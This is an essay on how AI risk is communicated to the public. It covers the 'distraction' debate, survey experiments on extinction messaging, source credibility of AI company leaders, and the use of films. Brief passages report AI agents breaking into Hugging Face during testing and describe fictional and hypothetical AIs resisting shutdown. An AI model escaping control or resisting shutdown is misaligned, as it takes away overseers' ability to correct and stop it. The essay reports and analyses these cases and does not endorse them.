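Some researchers think public talks about AI should deal with damage people can already see, and that talk of extinction distracts from it. Luccioni (2023) made this case in her TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*. She begins with an email from a stranger who told her that her work in AI was going to end humanity, and ends with her reply that focusing on AI's future existential risks "is a distraction from its current, very tangible ...".

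In between, Luccioni covers environmental damage, the use of artists' work without their consent, and bias, and offers a tool for each. She helped build a language model called Bloom and found that training it used as much energy as 30 homes use in a year and emitted 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. CodeCarbon, which she helped create, estimates such emissions while a model trains. Artists can use Have I Been Trained? to search training data for their own work, and Karla Ortiz and two other artists used what they found in a lawsuit against AI companies. On bias, she describes how police wrongly accused Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, of carjacking because an AI system had misidentified her. Luccioni's own tool shows how image generators picture 150 professions, with lawyers and chief executives almost always shown as men.

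The talk gives listeners more to do than most warnings about extinction, since anyone can try the tools. But measuring a harm doesn't reduce it, and Luccioni admits that nobody has yet used her bias tool to write a law. Her climate example is also weaker than it sounds, because 25 tonnes is less than two average Americans emit in a year. Companies have since trained far larger models, though. Woodruff's case, which doesn't depend on a forecast, is much stronger.

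Luccioni says that nobody knows what will happen in 10 or 20 years, and that people should work on the harms they do know about. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing what to study, but it doesn't show that a listener who worries about extinction will care less about Woodruff, which is what the word "distraction" implies.

### The case for and against distraction

Critics had made this charge before Luccioni's talk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth researcher. Within days, the four objected in a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarking AI-generated media, but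 complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and a few people gaining more power. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

DAIR's statement also objects that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to their machines. This is a good point even if warnings about the future don't distract anyone from present harms. A speaker who warns about extinction can answer this objection by saying that companies choose to build these systems and could choose not to.

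In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how a focus on extinction might distract from present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers and funders can take on only so many problems. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole debate can shift towards one danger. If extinction becomes a global priority, they argue, work on surveillance, disinformation and jobs will get less attention and funding. Remedies for future and present harms can also conflict. A rule against releasing AI models openly might help contain a dangerous system, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect large companies from competitors.

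Richards and colleagues would let research on extinction continue, but they don't want the risk ranked with pandemics and nuclear war. Much of their argument depends on their view that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. If they are right, even modest attention to it may be too much, but if the chance is anywhere near Christiano's 50%, concern about biased image generators could equally be called the distraction. The dispute is therefore partly about how large the risks are, and neither side can settle it by calling the other's concern a distraction.

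In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price responds to an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks, and the connections between them. Limited attention doesn't rule out caring about both. People might read about extinction in time they would otherwise spend on football, and interest in one danger of AI may lead them to read about others.

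*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds gaps between them. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms such as bias. But ChatGPT could have caused the investment, and the investment could have made people more worried about extinction. Even if the talk brought in money, that wouldn't mean people paid less attention to bias.

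### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge directly. They ran three *survey experiments*, studies that randomly assign people to different messages, or to none, and compare their answers. The experiments were online and involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results later.

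Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

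Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first study, they rated AI's "capability" of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about its impact and its likelihood within ten years. In the third study, they asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

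| What people rated | Scale | First result | Result in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The extinction headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the effect was less certain when participants in Study 3 rated this on a ten-point scale. The headlines didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they raised it slightly.

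The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and each person rated every statement, whereas Study 2 gave each person one statement of each kind. A calculation from Hoes and Gilardi's published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points in Study 3 is unlikely. Still, the two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

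People rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which is strange, since extinction would presumably be worse than biased decisions or lost jobs. Perhaps both ratings were near the top of the scale, or perhaps this is scope insensitivity again, as with the birds in the oil ponds.

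In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That claim is more careful than the paper's title, and better supported. Reading five headlines is much less exposure than hearing a 15-minute talk, and participants answered straight after reading them. A speaker can also say outright that present harms are trivial, which might lower concern about them more than a frightening headline does. The published results deal mainly with whether long-term risks distract people from present harms, and not with the reverse. Luccioni openly asks her audience to think less about the future, so her talk might well distract people from the risk of extinction.

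The experiments can't show how newspapers divide their pages, foundations their money or legislators their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. An editor with room for one AI story has to choose between the two risks, which survey participants don't have to do. So present harms can lose coverage even if every reader cares about both.

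Government actions in 2023 offer evidence for both sides. In October, five months after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, President Biden issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme dangers. Two days later, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park that dealt mostly with extreme dangers, though an international meeting has more reason than a national government to focus on global dangers. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the statement.

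*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The article itself criticizes wealthy countries for treating existential risk as the most important one while people in poorer countries already suffer, for instance from online misinformation in Kenya. By contrast, "present harms" in a TED talk usually means harms in America.

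At least one prominent critic no longer thinks that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical about extinction risk, praised Hoes and Gilardi's paper and admitted that he had been wrong. He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because campaigners on the two issues had often helped each other's causes without meaning to.

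### Why near harms register more easily

People may rate immediate harms as more likely simply because they are more likely. AI systems have already misidentified suspects and spread false stories, while human extinction caused by AI is still hypothetical. But psychologists have also found reasons why people can give a nearby problem more attention than its size justifies.

*Psychological distance* is how far something seems from a person's own here and now. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed the idea, describe four kinds of distance: in time, in space, between oneself and other people, and between what is real and what is only possible. People tend to think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. A child talking to a chatbot in the next room is close to a parent in all four ways. Extinction would affect the listener and the listener's town, but it seems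 far off in time and, to most people, hypothetical.

A speaker can try to make AI risk feel less distant by stressing the listener's personal risk, as Christiano did, but research on climate change suggests that this may not be enough. In *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change* (2015), Adrian Brügger and colleagues reviewed attempts to make people act by stressing effects close to them, and found that these hadn't worked as expected.

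People also remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the *self-reference effect*. In a 1977 experiment, T. B. Rogers and colleagues showed people a series of adjectives and asked a question about each, such as whether it was in large letters, rhymed with another word or described them. People later remembered best the words they had compared with themselves. A listener who hears that AI may replace accountants will probably remember it longer if she is an accountant. The experiment tested only memory, though, so it doesn't show whether she would be more likely to act on the warning.

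The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most said the first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but K is more often third in ordinary text. In the same way, a news story about one child's death can make such deaths seem frequent. AI has never caused an extinction that people could remember, and the examples that come to mind are from *The Terminator*. This is probably why so many speakers begin by apologising for science fiction.

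Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors use all this to argue against leading with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper for the Seismic Foundation, which works on public communication about AI, they say people have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. They also appeal to exponential growth bias and to terror management theory, for which the evidence is poor. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate in messages about AI.

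They use Google searches as a sign of which messages reach the public. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even around the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, then rose when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped at the same time. This looks like the availability heuristic, but people search for many reasons, and a jump that lasts a few weeks may not change any votes.

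One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which Trippenbach and colleagues count among the films that mobilised people. They reply that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. If so, the obstacle is the lack of anything to compare extinction with, rather than extinction itself, and that could change.

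### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

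The survey used *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. Each question shows a few messages, and the respondent picks the most compelling and the least compelling. Suppose someone sees one message each on jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as most compelling and extinction as least. She has ranked jobs above the other three, and children and weapons above extinction. Her two choices therefore give five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of children and weapons unknown.

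Now suppose 100 people answer the same question. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of "least" choices from the number of "most" choices. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 5 | 50 | −45 |

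In the real test, each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. A person therefore saw each message about three times, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times in all. The advantage of MaxDiff is that people have to choose between messages. If asked to rate each message from 1 to 5, many people would give everything a 4.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract goes too far in calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

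MaxDiff only compares messages with each other. The scores in the table add up to zero, and they would do so whether all four messages affected people strongly or hardly at all. Extinction could come last if 80% of people would sign a petition about jobs and 70% would sign one about extinction, or if the figures were 8% and 1%. A campaigner would treat these situations very differently, but the scores don't distinguish between them. The test also didn't record whether anybody signed anything or changed their beliefs.

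This is why the result is compatible with the experiments that found extinction messages effective. Roniger's fear article and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines both raised readers' estimates of the risk compared with those of people who had read nothing. A message about extinction can move people even if they find one about their job more compelling.

Messages about present harms also didn't always score better than messages about future ones. AI-related inequality and mental health problems already exist, but messages about them scored worse than those about weapons of mass destruction, which for most Americans are a future danger. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security at the time raised the weapons score. The low score for mental health came largely from one message, in which AI was "a good therapist" until it made the user doubt what was real. Without that message,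 the theme averaged about zero. If one badly chosen message can lower a theme's average that much, three messages on existential risk are not many to judge that theme by.

Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, but people in focus groups who cared a lot about jobs rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. If a talk about jobs leads people to retrain instead of contacting their representative, it won't do much for AI policy. Messages about children may be more dependable, since their scores varied least from one message to another.

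Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers, and they designed the test to find what best mobilises people. That aim affected which question they asked, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong. Someone who wants listeners to understand the risk would want to know what people believed after hearing each message, and would not drop extinction just because another subject produced more signatures.

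The timing matters more, because the test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company where Luccioni worked when she gave her TED talk. Computer systems that escape their makers' control are now a present harm as well as a future one, though so far a small one. Extinction is no less hypothetical than before, so it might still come last in a new test, but a message about loss of control might not.

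### Whether it is honest to lead with a near harm

Some people whose main worry is extinction choose to talk about other things first. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, says that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", meaning worries about children, jobs and data centres. He says advocates who refuse to raise these issues aren't getting anywhere.

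The objection is that this uses people. A mother who signs a petition about chatbots may feel tricked when she learns that the organiser mainly wants to stop superintelligence. The organiser also has a reason to pick the harm that moves people most rather than the most serious one. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* comes close to recommending this when it calls vivid stories useful, "regardless of how common they may be", for raising AI's *salience*, which is how high the issue ranks among the problems people think important. If such a story leads parents to greatly overestimate how often chatbots contribute to suicide, the speaker has misled them, even if the story is true.

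The choice of message can also affect the reputation of AI safety advocates. *Transformer* quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives. Hiding the main motive would make it even harder for outsiders to know this.

Still, every speaker leaves things out, and a person can sincerely worry about both harm to teenagers and human extinction. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms", and that the underlying problem is a set of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody. On that view, a speaker who starts with jobs hasn't changed the subject. McCoy is only partly right, because a company with admirable owners, or a democratic government, could also lose control of a badly aligned superintelligence.

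Leading with a present harm is probably honest if the speaker would want it fixed even without any risk of extinction, describes it accurately, and tells the audience which risk worries the speaker most. Sherman at least says openly that extinction is his primary concern. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that saying so needn't make audiences much less concerned about present harms, since people who read about extinction stayed worried about them. Some listeners will find the risk of extinction far-fetched and trust the speaker less, but they would lose even more trust if they discovered the speaker's main concern later.

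A talk can move more easily from present harm to future catastrophe when the two are connected. At TED, Tristan Harris, who used to work on design ethics at Google, began with social media before turning to AI. He argued that companies competing for attention had predictably produced an anxious generation, and that people were about to make the same mistake with AI. The harm from social media is evidence for his claim about incentives, and listeners can check whether that claim also applies to AI. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's despair can also illustrate the alignment problem, because its makers didn't intend this and couldn't fully prevent it. A discussion of job losses can lead naturally to gradual disempowerment, since people whose work nobody needs have less bargaining power.

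*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) draws another connection, arguing that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country full of false information may cope badly with a pandemic. This is plausible, but it differs from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments, so a speaker who fears a rogue superintelligence should not present disinformation as an early stage of that danger.

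### Whether the resulting laws would help

Speakers who focus on present harm also need the resulting concern to help reduce long-term risk. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could produce laws with much wider uses, including safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for damage, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy became one lasting agenda. They call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction, and warn that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans.

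Such laws may not reduce the risk of losing control, because that depends on details that a campaign about children has little reason to get right. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't show whether a model can break out of a secure environment. Testing before release can also come too late. The July 2026 attack happened while OpenAI was still testing the models. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents after which someone could sue them, but no one could sue after human extinction. Audits and whistleblower protection look more useful, provided they cover what companies do with their models internally.

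The message about jobs scored best in the message test, but laws about jobs would probably do the least to reduce long-term AI risk. Voters who fear unemployment may ask for retraining, better benefits or a tax on automation, and none of these would make a powerful AI system easier to correct or stop. A limit on automating AI research would be relevant, but few voters who worry about jobs are thinking of AI researchers' jobs.

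Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a broad popular movement would end up neglecting extinction risk. According to *Transformer*, he thinks the causes that draw crowds, such as halting data centres, don't always make good policy, and that a badly run movement could waste the field's expert credibility and the mild support most people already give to regulation. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the groups that take part will shape the result. Both could be right, in which case people who worry about loss of control should join the coalition but bargain for specific clauses, such as outside inspection of models before companies use them internally.

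## Who is speaking and why they are believed

Most people who watch a talk on AI risk have never trained a model, and few can check everything in the talk, so they judge the claims partly by judging the speaker. Psychologists call a speaker's believability *source credibility* and usually divide it into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker will report it honestly). A mechanic who says your brakes need replacing has the expertise, but you may doubt his trustworthiness because he also sells brakes.

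In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles but varied the source they named. One article was about whether anyone could build a nuclear-powered submarine, which didn't exist yet. Some students read that it came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's position when the source was credible, compared with about 7% when it wasn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, though later studies found this fading only under some conditions. A trusted speaker may therefore make a talk on AI more persuasive at first without having much effect on what people believe a month later.

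### What each kind of speaker asks people to trust

Bostrom ran a research institute at Oxford and had published a book on superintelligence before his TED talk. Sam Harris has a doctorate in neuroscience and a large following as an author, but he has never worked as an AI researcher. They sell books about their ideas, but neither sells AI. Both argue from stated premises, so a careful viewer can check whether the conclusion follows. But the viewer has to trust that they describe the technology fairly and haven't left out a good objection. That requires a lot of trust in Harris, who relies on other people's knowledge of AI.

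Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024. These credentials are easy to check, but the prizes were awarded for research, not forecasting. Yann LeCun, who also shared that Turing Award, thinks fears of an AI takeover are misplaced, so viewers can't decide whom to believe from prizes alone.

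Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say that acclaimed scientists bring considerable legitimacy and media attention to warnings about extinction. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers even defined the dangerous kind of AI as sentient or self-aware. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but not of Russell's argument. They also left out blogs and books, where much of the debate takes place.

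Scientists can't count on the public's trust either. According to *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*, people's unease extends to the scientists who develop AI and their ability to manage its risks. This may make scientists who warn about AI less credible, because listeners may not distinguish them from the people who build it.

Company leaders can see unreleased models and internal test results that other speakers can't. Audiences can check what a company does, such as which models it releases and whether it lets outsiders in, but they have to rely on its leader's account of the private evidence. Few people trust these leaders. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust*,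 describes a poll of 1,088 people in which most respondents distrusted every one of nine prominent industry leaders. About 75% distrusted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, even though the company has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the big AI companies.

A former employee has had some of the same access and no longer depends on the company for a salary. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed over 172 million times, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Outsiders can check that such a person held the job and gave it up, but not what they saw there. A former employee may also still want attention, a new job or revenge.

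Coxon claims that people working in AI believe it could kill everyone, and some of his colleagues have said so themselves. Besides Hubinger, Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) reports that in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to slow development. Coxon was clearly right about some of his colleagues. But the letter asked for time for safety measures to catch up, which someone could support without expecting extinction, and employees who think the risk is negligible have little reason to resign or post about it.

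### Whether company warnings are advertising

On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a nearly 4,000-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* reports that Sam Altman agreed and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

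Many people didn't believe AI companies that asked to be regulated. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that they were begging for regulation and said it came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

A law professor made a similar charge in the online magazine Flux in 2023, after many AI executives signed the statement on extinction risk. He called "doomsaying" great marketing, but he also thought most signatories were genuinely worried. That concession makes the charge more convincing, because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Even if Amodei believes every word he writes, he is still telling investors that his industry makes something extraordinarily powerful when he says that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. Talking about a future catastrophe is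 also cheaper than fixing the bias and errors in current products. If the government responds by requiring audits and licences, a giant company can afford them more easily than a start-up can. A company that benefits from a message also has a reason to repeat it and to promote the people who believe it, so even sincere warnings can spread for commercial reasons.

The timing in 2026 gave sceptics more reason for doubt. As TechRadar points out, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in the same month as the call for a slowdown, and nobody had yet named a future model that the call would delay. *National Review*, which The Week quotes, suspected that Amodei and Altman wanted the government to protect their position at the top of the industry.

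The usual reply is that scientists with no AI company to promote say much the same thing. Bostrom gave his TED talk in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI was founded and about six years before Anthropic was, so he can't have been advertising their products. The companies therefore didn't invent the argument, but they could still have adopted it because it suited them. The law professor also thinks academics can gain from the argument, because an extinction risk makes their field look important and attracts donations.

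Warning people that your product might kill them is also a strange way to advertise it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. If the warnings were meant to win over the public, they have failed, though investors may react differently. The industry is also divided over the message. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. If warnings reliably brought in money, these leaders might be expected to issue them too.

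The best evidence of sincerity is a warning that goes against the speaker's own interests. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read the views of either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he wanted weaker courts, but he was very persuasive when he wanted stronger ones, which would have been bad for him. Some AI companies have made similar sacrifices. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, and TechRadar notes that Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Outsiders can't easily tell how large these sacrifices were, or whether OpenAI had other reasons to wait.

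Amodei also promised to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could help a lot, because outsiders could then check some of what the public now takes on trust. But it will only help if the evaluators can publish what they find, which the METR researchers who visited Anthropic could not.

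In *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Molina Avila (2025) found that OpenAI presents AI both as a solution to humanity's greatest problems and as a possible catastrophe. She argues that this is a strategy for keeping its lead and shaping the debate. The combination does suit OpenAI commercially, since it presents the company as both understanding the danger and offering the benefits. But someone who sincerely thought AI was both very useful and very dangerous would write much the same things, so a close reading can't establish the company's motive.

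Self-interest matters most when a speaker asks people to rely on private knowledge, and much less when listeners can follow the argument themselves or outsiders have investigated the event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) fits this quite well. Engagious, a research firm, played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August, and participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, it replaced the warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, and participants stopped treating catastrophic risk as scaremongering. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and doesn't give the number of participants, so the incident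 may not explain the whole change.

### What films do for the argument

When people in the August groups heard about Hugging Face, they named films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, also mentioned *The Terminator* in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), saying people relate to it. He said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. His biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

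Films save a speaker time because audiences already know what a machine uprising is supposed to look like. But films also make the idea easy to dismiss. A viewer who has seen a small group of heroes defeat the robots may treat the whole subject as entertainment, or expect a happy ending. Films also usually make the machine hateful or conscious, so speakers have to explain that their arguments require neither.

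The films are closer to the arguments than speakers tend to admit. In *Terminator 2*, the military's computer attacks because its operators panic and try to switch it off. In *2001*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew after learning that two astronauts plan to disconnect it. Russell's coffee robot also resists being switched off. A speaker could point out this similarity, then say which parts the screenwriters added for excitement.

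Most speakers disown science fiction, as Bostrom, Bengio and Booch do. In its August script, Engagious acknowledged that the risk sounded like Hollywood, which may be why so many people brought up films. Other speakers find the association useful. Vance told companies that if they were "building Frankenstein", they should stop. In May 2024, Altman posted the single word "her" about a new version of ChatGPT that had a realistic voice. *Her* is a film about a man who falls in love with his AI assistant.

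*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a dissertation on how British newspapers covered existential risk from AI, cites a study by Roe and Perkins of headlines from the first five months of 2023. The most common theme was impending danger, with 248 headlines, or 37% of the total. Horváthová argues that commercial pressure leads editors to favour sensational headlines, which seems likely. But a count of headlines doesn't measure how readers interpreted them, and a headline about danger isn't necessarily about extinction.

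### How blunt to be

In 2025, before his book with Yudkowsky came out, Nate Soares argued that people who worry about extinction from AI should say so plainly. He thinks many of them talk about a milder danger, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, because it sounds more respectable. Others, he says, mention extinction with visible embarrassment, and listeners conclude that the idea must be embarrassing. He thinks someone who puts the risk at 25% should say confidently that a 25% risk is outrageous, without faking certainty or getting lost in a debate about whether the number should be 90%.

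Soares' evidence comes mostly from experience. He and people who agree with him describe meetings with elected officials that went better when the speaker was frank, and endorsements for the book from people they hadn't expected to win over. One critic replied that these stories show which beliefs officials receive well, not how to express them. Another thought Soares' approach would have made a Californian AI safety bill harder to pass by giving opponents an easier target. Soares remembered thinking so too at the time, but expected a blunter bill to improve the public debate. The governor vetoed the bill even in its milder form.

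People who share Yudkowsky's worries about AI disagree about whether his manner helps him persuade audiences. After his TED talk, one admirer complained that his manner makes people look for reasons to disagree, and that he was creating opponents who would hurt the movement. As evidence, the admirer said that other commentators often sounded more irritated when they brought up Yudkowsky than when they brought up Hinton or Tegmark. Another reader questioned the comparison, because Yudkowsky was also the most vocal and would attract the most irritation whatever his manner. His defenders pointed to the standing ovation. They thought his bluntness and lack of polish made him look sincere, like a scientist with bad news and nothing to sell. But a TED audience tends to be generous, and people also laughed nervously during the talk.

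None of this is strong evidence. An experiment could settle some of it by having one speaker give the same argument bluntly to some people and cautiously to others. The closest result is that readers found Roniger's fear article less credible than her other articles, but it differed from them in more than bluntness.

In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, people acting as jurors found a confident witness more believable than a hesitant one. But once they learned that both had made a mistake, they preferred the witness who had admitted to being unsure about that detail. Soares' advice should therefore work best for claims that are unlikely to turn out wrong, for example that companies are trying to build something they don't understand. A speaker who is equally confident about a date may lose credibility if the date turns out to be wrong.

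### An argument for conservatives

In September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave a 15-minute talk called "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything" at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including Trump administration staff. Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, which gave this audience a reason to trust him that a computer science prize might not have given them.

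He covered extinction quickly, with familiar points about systems that nobody understands and warnings from Hinton, Bengio and company heads. Then he said that many people seem oddly unconcerned about it, and spent most of his time on how superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if everyone survived. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of San Francisco and fathers would no longer earn a living for their families. He compared AI systems to immigrants who take people's jobs and never assimilate, and said that the industry was building itself a false god out of sand, since chips are made of silicon. He called for a worldwide shutdown of work on superintelligence and wanted people to treat those who build it as evil.

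Miller's talk keeps much of the standard argument but changes the reasons to care about it. It also overstates how worried AI researchers are. Miller said almost everyone in AI understands that building superintelligence is like Russian roulette, and that they only disagree about whether the gun holds one bullet or five. One bullet in six chambers is a 17% risk, but half the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or less.

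When Miller published the text of his talk, one reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and genetic technology, and thought it would be manipulative to imply that he did if he didn't. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades, was now an agnostic, and didn't object to modest genetic selection. He does seem to hold most of the views he appealed to, but his answer would probably have surprised some people at the conference. A speaker who gains trust by being on the audience's side needs to be careful about what the audience will assume.

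Miller judged the talk a success because he got good questions and interviews with conservative media. Nobody measured whether it changed minds. The talk also went online, where liberals can hear him describe AI as a liberal project and its developers as conservatives' political enemies. If many speakers on both sides linked AI to their opponents, people might start to choose their view of AI by party.

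### Whether AI risk divides the parties

Until recently, worry about AI mostly didn't divide along party lines. In 2023, conservatives were if anything slightly more worried than liberals, according to the Reuters/Ipsos poll described in *61% of Americans believe AI threatens civilization, reveals new poll* (Papadopoulos, 2023) and the earlier figures in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) found the parties almost equally concerned in June 2025. The newer figures in the table come from YouGov, the AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times, and a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down by presidential vote.

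| Source and date | What people said | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos, May 2023 | AI could threaten humankind | 60% | 70% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Blaze Media, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% |
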